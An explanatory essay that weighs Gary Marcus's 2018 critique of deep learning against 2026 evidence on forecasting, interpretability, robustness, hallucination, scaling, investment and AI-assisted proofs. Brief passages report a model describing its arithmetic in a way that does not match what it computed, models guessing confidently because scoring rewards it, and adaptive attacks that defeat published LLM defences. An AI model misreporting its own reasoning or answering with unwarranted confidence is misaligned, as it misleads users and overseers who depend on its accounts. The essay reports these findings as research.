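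The rules of politics and markets can change. A new law may alter how an election works, and traders who discover a pattern in prices tend to remove it by trading on it. The best test of AI in these areas is forecasting against people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots, on the forecasting site Metaculus. The people won by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. However, the top four individual forecasters were all human, and a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points.

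The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result against people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute last collected those people's forecasts in 2024 and estimates how they would have done since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. The objection does not apply to the Metaculus comparison, in which the people were still competing. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now matches the best people on traditional questions, but asks how well this carries over to other kinds of question, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, which involves causes as well as prediction.

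Another, simpler problem with change is that an LLM's weights stay fixed after training, so the model alone has no information about later events. A search tool supplies that information by adding current text to the prompt. Vu and colleagues found in *FreshLLMs* (2023) that adding search results greatly improved GPT-4's answers to questions about changing facts. Continued training can update the weights themselves, but it is slower and can reduce accuracy. In a 2024 study, Gekhman and colleagues found that an LLM was slow to learn new facts this way, and that as it learned them, it gave more false answers about facts it had learned earlier.

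Limit 8, that deep learning presumes a largely stable world, has been reduced, chiefly with outside help such as search. AI systems now forecast human affairs about as well as skilled people, but an LLM without search still relies on information from before its training ended.

### Transparency

In ordinary software, programmers can give a variable a name such as "last_character_typed", but the developers of a neural network can identify each unit only by its position. Marcus thought this could be a liability in financial trading and medical diagnosis, where people may want to know how a system reached a decision, although he left open how much it would matter if systems became robust enough.

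Researchers can now label much of what happens inside a network. A single unit often responds to many unrelated things, so they use a method called a sparse autoencoder to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum:

activity ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed pattern of activity called a feature, and each *f* is the strength of that feature. For any one input, nearly all the strengths are zero, which makes it easier to see what each feature responds to. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted millions of features from the LLM Claude 3 Sonnet. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they increased its strength, the model mentioned the bridge in answers to unrelated questions.

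Researchers can also trace some of the steps that lead to a model's answer. In 2025 another Anthropic group asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", so the Texas features had helped cause the original answer. The group wrote that its method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

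A model's explanation of how it reached an answer is not reliable evidence of what it computed. Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When researchers asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the one.

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team stopped treating a complete explanation of a model's mechanisms as its main aim. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* states that this has proved difficult, whereas translating the model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such translations as the basis for some of the monitors it runs on its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

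Limit 5, that deep learning is not transparent enough, still holds. Specialists can partly explain some of a network's answers, but a doctor or trader cannot get an explanation of its decision that is complete enough to check.

### Trust

Marcus wrote that deep learning does well on much of a given domain but is easily fooled. Networks had mistaken yellow and black stripes for a school bus, lightly defaced stop signs for speed limit signs, and a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. Researchers had known of this weakness since 2013 but had not found a robust solution.

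Researchers still have no general defence against inputs altered to fool a network. Training a network on altered images makes it harder to fool, but usually lowers its accuracy on normal images somewhat and protects best against the kinds of alteration used in the training. For some classifiers, researchers can prove that no change to an image below a certain size will alter the answer, but the proof doesn't cover larger changes. LLMs have the same weakness with text. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never worked, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

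LLMs have added another problem, because they confidently state falsehoods even when no one is trying to trick them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues trace this to two causes. Pretraining teaches a model to produce plausible text, and some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern the model could use to work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

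The other cause is that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 10% chance of being right then has a higher expected score than an admission of ignorance, so developers who train for high scores encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues suggest subtracting *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and a guess that is right with probability *p* has the expected score

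*p* − 3(1 − *p*)

which is above zero only if *p* is more than 0.75.

OpenAI reported results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly but 26% incorrectly, because it declined to answer the other 52%. A test that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini higher, even though it gave far more wrong answers.

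Newer models still make such errors on important questions. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots run for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version.

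Models also find it hard to recognise when a question cannot be answered. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave them stories and data and asked for the size of various effects, some of which the data could not establish. Models that got nearly all the answerable questions right declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. Their ranges, which should have contained the true value 95% of the time, did so less often, usually because they were too narrow.

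Limit 9, that people cannot fully trust deep learning's answers, still holds, even though the best models make fewer false statements when their developers let them decline to answer. A determined attacker can also still fool the networks.

### Engineering

Marcus took the idea behind limit 10 from an essay by Sculley and colleagues at Google, which called machine learning "the high-interest credit card of technical debt". Technical debt is the future work that programmers create when they choose a quick solution over a sound one. A team can quickly build a network that works under familiar conditions, but must keep checking and repairing it as conditions change. Repairs are difficult because the parts of a network depend on one another, and retraining it to fix one mistake may change its answers elsewhere.

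Marcus also cited a 2015 talk by the researcher Léon Bottou, who contrasted machine learning with building an aircraft engine. Engineers build the engine from simpler parts, each with a guarantee of how it will perform within stated limits, so they can work out how the whole engine will perform. A trained network has no such guarantee, so a product that relies on one has none either.

Limit 10 applies when a neural network is part of the product, so it doesn't cover using AI to write ordinary software. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude converted about 535,000 lines in 11 days. This is remarkable engineering, but the result is ordinary code that contains no network and that people can read and test.

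One requirement for such a product is that it behaves the same way each time. Leban and colleagues ran 12 AI agents three times through the same exam in causal data analysis. On its 97 questions with a simple right or wrong answer, five of the agents did as follows:

| Model | Right in at least one run | Right in all three runs | Result varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.8% | 86.6% | 8.2% |
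| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.7% | 81.4% | 9.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 89.7% | 68.0% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.7% | 63.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 75.3% | 32.0% | 43.3% |

GPT-5.5 could answer nearly as many of the questions as its successor, GPT-6 Astra, but was much less likely to answer them every time. Consistency is therefore improving, at least on this kind of task, but it is worse in longer investigations. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, another recent OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, attempted the same cases three times and succeeded in 43%, 22% and 31% of them.

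Performance in one setting also remains a poor guide to performance in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best models at answering causal questions that Chen and colleagues had specified, yet it almost never repaired a failing system. GPT-6 Astra was the best at repairs but was well behind on the causal questions.

Marcus's tenth limit, that deep learning is difficult to engineer with, still applies. Agents have become more consistent, but developers cannot guarantee how a network will behave in conditions they have not tested.

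### Limits shared by all statistical learning

Marcus called deep learning "just a statistical technique" and observed that all such techniques perform worse when their assumptions don't hold. Limit 8 is the clearest example, since any method fitted to past data can fail when the process behind the data changes. Google Flu Trends, which used a single equation rather than deep learning, failed in this way.

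Limit 7 is equally general, because different causal structures can produce the same correlations. Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, compare a chain, in which A affects B and B affects C, with a fork, in which B affects both A and C. In both, A and C are correlated, but not among cases with the same value of B. Without further assumptions, no amount of passive observation can distinguish the two structures. Changing A can distinguish them, because C then changes only in the chain. They also prove that common training methods cannot separate causal structures that produce nearly identical data, but their proof assumes a simplified kind of training that may not describe LLMs.

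Limit 10 also applies beyond deep learning, since Sculley and Bottou were both writing about machine learning as a whole. Much of limit 9 does too. Spammers were rewording their messages to get past simple statistical filters long before 2012, and the argument of Kalai and colleagues about rare facts does not depend on the model being a neural network.

Limit 5, opacity, is the exception. Arizona State University lecture slides on the paper cite decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, as an example of an explainable method. A small tree is easy to follow. But many practical systems combine hundreds of trees and are also hard to follow, so some of the opacity Marcus described comes from size rather than from deep learning itself.

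## The predicted wall, the feared AI winter and the proposed hybrid systems

Besides listing ten limits, Marcus made three broader claims in the 2018 paper, which people often conflate. He suggested that deep learning might be nearing a wall, where progress would stall. He warned that hype could lead to an AI winter, a long, sharp fall in AI funding and interest. And he recommended hybrid systems as the remedy. Any of these claims could be right without the others. For example, investors could abandon a technology that was still improving, and hybrid systems could work best even if progress with neural networks alone never stalled.

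### The wall

Marcus wrote in the paper's introduction that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". He gave no date and no measure of progress, so the claim is hard to prove wrong. He supported it partly with the opinions of other researchers, including François Chollet, who had written in December 2017 that deep learning had reached diminishing returns in vision and speech, the fields it had transformed.

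Marcus made the claim more specific in March 2022, in the Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Despite the title, he wrote only that the field "may already be running into scaling limits". Scaling means improving networks by increasing their size, data and computing power. OpenAI was its leading advocate.

The case for scaling rested on a regularity that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published in 2020. They measured a network's loss, which is lower the better the network predicts text. When data and computing power were plentiful, they found that

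loss ≈ (*N*₀ / *N*)^0.076

where *N* is the number of weights and *N*₀ is a constant. Making a network ten times larger multiplies its loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, which is a fall of 16%. The next fall of 16% takes another tenfold increase. Diminishing returns of this kind are part of the scaling law, so they do not show that scaling has failed. A wall would mean that loss stopped falling as the law predicts, or that a lower loss stopped making models more capable.

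Marcus thought that both could happen. He compared the scaling law to Moore's law, the trend in the number of transistors on a chip, which held for decades and then arguably slowed. He also argued that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, and cited research from DeepMind and elsewhere in which the gains from scaling faltered on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, objected in early 2025 that new models soon overcame the failures Marcus listed. GPT-3 correctly answered most of the questions that Marcus had used against GPT-2, and GPT-4 most of those he had used against GPT-3. When Marcus published new mistakes by the free version of ChatGPT, Todd put the same questions to OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which made none of those mistakes.

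Marcus answers this kind of objection by arguing that correcting a model's errors on particular examples does not make it generalize. In his 2024 review of the essay, *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he wrote that scaling had helped but had solved none of the problems he had raised. He judged the essay "right on the money", though he would have softened the title slightly to make clear that progress in some directions does not mean progress in all. His answer would be stronger if models had improved only on questions he had published, but the best models now also do well on unfamiliar puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI-3.

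Broader measures show no stall. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. According to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. Epoch had estimated in September that the top score was rising by about 14 points a year. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's own models began improving faster by a similar factor in late 2025.

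Progress in pretraining has sped up too. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these losses for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

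This may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. On that view, the steep fall shows OpenAI catching up. The Epoch index has not sped up to match the fall. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested in December that the mismatch may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

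Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for results such as solving a problem. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. If those scores are on Epoch's scale, the 22-point gap is about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate.

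In *Five ways in which the last 3 months* (2025), Marcus argued that such gains supported his 2022 essay because the industry had needed new techniques, such as giving models more time to reason. He admitted that he had not foreseen how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing research reports, might work. He told Communications of the ACM that the 2022 essay was about why scaling would not lead to general intelligence.

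The claim that scaling alone will not suffice is more modest than the claim that progress will stall, and it has held up better. Developers did come to rely on reasoning training and tools as well as larger networks. But the reinforcement learning used in reasoning training adjusts the weights of the same networks by back-propagation, so it is a form of deep learning. In 2018 Marcus wrote of a wall for deep learning as a whole, and no such wall has appeared.

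Lovely (2026), in *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall*, counts three occasions when commentators announced a wall: Marcus's essay, reports in late 2024 that larger models were bringing smaller gains, and the disappointing release of GPT-5 in 2025. Lovely explains that each method improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and that researchers have so far found another method in time. This accounts for both the local slowdowns and the steady overall trend, but it doesn't guarantee that researchers will find the next method.

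### The winter

Marcus thought disappointment could bring another AI winter like that of the 1970s, when funding collapsed after the 1973 Lighthill report described AI as too brittle and narrow for practical use. If driverless cars proved unsafe at scale, for example, or never became fully autonomous despite many promises, the whole field could face a sharp downturn in popularity and funding.

Driverless cars did disappoint for years. In 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, a company they had jointly backed, and in 2024 General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis. No AI winter followed, because by then chatbots had given investors a new reason to spend. Meanwhile, Waymo began carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities.

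By November 2026 Marcus was warning of a different danger, that AI companies might never earn enough to justify the money spent on them. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, posted on November 13, he noted that over six months shares of the chip maker Nvidia had fallen 29%, Oracle 35%, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, 54%. He thought this looked like a bubble bursting, though he admitted that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer" than he expected. Three days later, in *Game over, man?*, he wrote that it looked like "game over for the current AI bubble" and doubted that Anthropic could justify the price it hoped for in its coming stock listing.

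Anthropic went ahead with its IPO on November 19. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026), it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and the price rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion. The offer price implied a value of about $1.5 trillion. Marcus had written that Anthropic once hoped for $2 trillion and would now be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. He was close on the price but wrong to suggest that the market was finished. *Fortune* reported that the shares fell below $83 within a week but by December 4 stood about 45% above the offer price, which implies a value of roughly $2.2 trillion.

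Nvidia had lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, shortly before Marcus's posts. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that share prices dropped so far that President Trump intervened to reinstate Huang.

An AI winter requires funders and customers to withdraw for years. A fall in share prices is not yet a winter, because investors can change their expectations of a company's earnings in a day. Customers have not withdrawn. *Fortune*'s *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, although the company made an operating loss of $567 million. After the dot-com crash of 2000, many internet companies failed while use of the internet continued to grow.

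A crash could still lead to a winter if companies depend on borrowed money. Marcus pointed out that Nvidia had been financing some of the companies that buy its chips, so if Nvidia became more cautious, they could be unable to pay for new data centres. Reuters's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank, which had a similar concern to Marcus's, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that share prices depended on AI delivering the expected profits. However, money is still flowing into AI on a scale far beyond anything in 2018.

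In the 2018 paper, Marcus's greatest fear was that researchers would settle on a limited kind of model because it brought quick results, and would neglect riskier ideas that might lead further. This worried him more than a crash or an AI winter. He wanted researchers to explore alternatives, including hybrid systems.

### The remedy

Marcus proposed that deep learning handle perception and symbolic AI handle inference and abstraction. He also wanted researchers to build "microprocessor-like operations" into neural networks. A microprocessor runs every program with a small set of basic instructions, such as copying a value from one place to another. A network with a built-in copy instruction could copy odd numbers as easily as even ones, whatever its training examples. Marcus cited the differentiable neural computer as an early step. In this 2016 DeepMind system, a network learned to read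 from and write to a separate memory.

In the Nautilus essay he added several reasons for combining the two approaches. People have already written down much of the world's knowledge in symbols, and symbolic programs do arithmetic more reliably than networks and are easier to verify. He also described a 2021 contest in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by about three to one.

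#### Claude Code

In April 2026 Marcus argued that the industry had adopted his remedy. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which an LLM writes, runs and corrects software. After its source code leaked, Marcus pointed in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* to a 3,167-line program at its centre. The program has 486 branch points, where if-then rules determine what it does next, and the rules are nested up to 12 deep. Marcus compared this to classical symbolic AI and concluded that Claude Code succeeded because it was a hybrid, not because of scaling. He added that any system that calls ordinary code relies on symbolic AI for an important part of its work.

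Under that definition, nearly any product that uses a neural network would count as a hybrid, because almost all software contains if-then rules. One reader replied under the post that developers had surrounded LLMs with such rules almost from the start, for instance by searching GPT-3's output for forbidden text. GPT-3 was far less capable at programming, so rules alone cannot explain the advance. The model matters, and so does the software around it, since different harnesses led to different scores on ARC-AGI-3.

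A network that calls ordinary software is also a weaker kind of hybrid than the paper proposed. Marcus had wanted operations on variables inside the network, so that it would generalize better. Claude Code puts a conventional program around an unchanged network. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, another of Marcus's examples, lies in between. During its training, simple rules checked certain kinds of answer and rewarded the correct ones. The rules influenced what the network learned, but it answers questions without them.

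#### Proofs in mathematics

Mathematics is a clearer test because the symbolic part's contribution is easier to see. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, and Mathlib is a large library of mathematics that volunteers have written in it.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several independently written programs had checked the steps, and two others had confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's version of the hypothesis.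 Rubinstein separately checked all 175,187 files in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and found no errors.

Alpöge and Claude both contributed ideas. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge said he led the work from a simpler problem to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains the step that Alpöge credits to Claude. An older proof of a related theorem uses polynomials that are zero many times over at the same point, a property with no obvious counterpart among whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating it with a chain of transformations called theta lifts. For a sum over primes of length *X*, the chain would have about √*X* links.

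This is a hybrid system, but it divides the work differently from how Marcus proposed. The network did much of the reasoning, and the symbolic program checked it. Lean was still needed to establish that the result was correct, because nobody could read 17 million lines, and Maier notes that at first not even Alpöge could explain the whole proof. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

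OpenAI's results of October 2026 relied less on human guidance. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). It posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of the problems it was given.

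The Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that only about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. A model can evidently produce new mathematics without a formal proof, but Lean may still have played a role earlier in the process. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, written the day after the release, Marcus complained that OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained the model or whether the model had used Lean while searching for proofs. He concluded that the system could be a step towards general intelligence or just a clever use of Lean in a field where computers can check the answers.

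In other cases the Lean version clearly came after the proof. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) describes a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found the proof on October 18, and the Lean version followed a day later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had completed in the 1990s, into checkable form. Symbolic checking made both proofs more certain, but it played no part in finding at least the Fermat proof. OpenAI's release shows why the added certainty matters. The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error that a complete Lean proof would have ruled out.

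Marcus accepted that the Riemann proof was "truly, genuinely amazing". But in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, he argued that it depended on an exceptional mathematician, on Lean and on the more than two million lines of mathematics in Mathlib. Few other fields have anything similar. He compared the result to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess. He also called the proof inelegant because it ran to 250,000 pages. According to Le Fil IA's *« C'était une blague »* (2026), Alpöge said the next day that the figure was a joke.

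The comparison with Deep Blue is doubtful, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas LLMs that prove theorems also write software and answer everyday questions. Marcus's point about checking is stronger. When a computer can check whether an answer is right, developers can reward correct answers during training and discard wrong ones afterwards. This is harder for a business plan or a medical decision. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a test of six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

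Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan hold a partly similar view. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. But they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think the pace of its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change, and less on what the systems can do.
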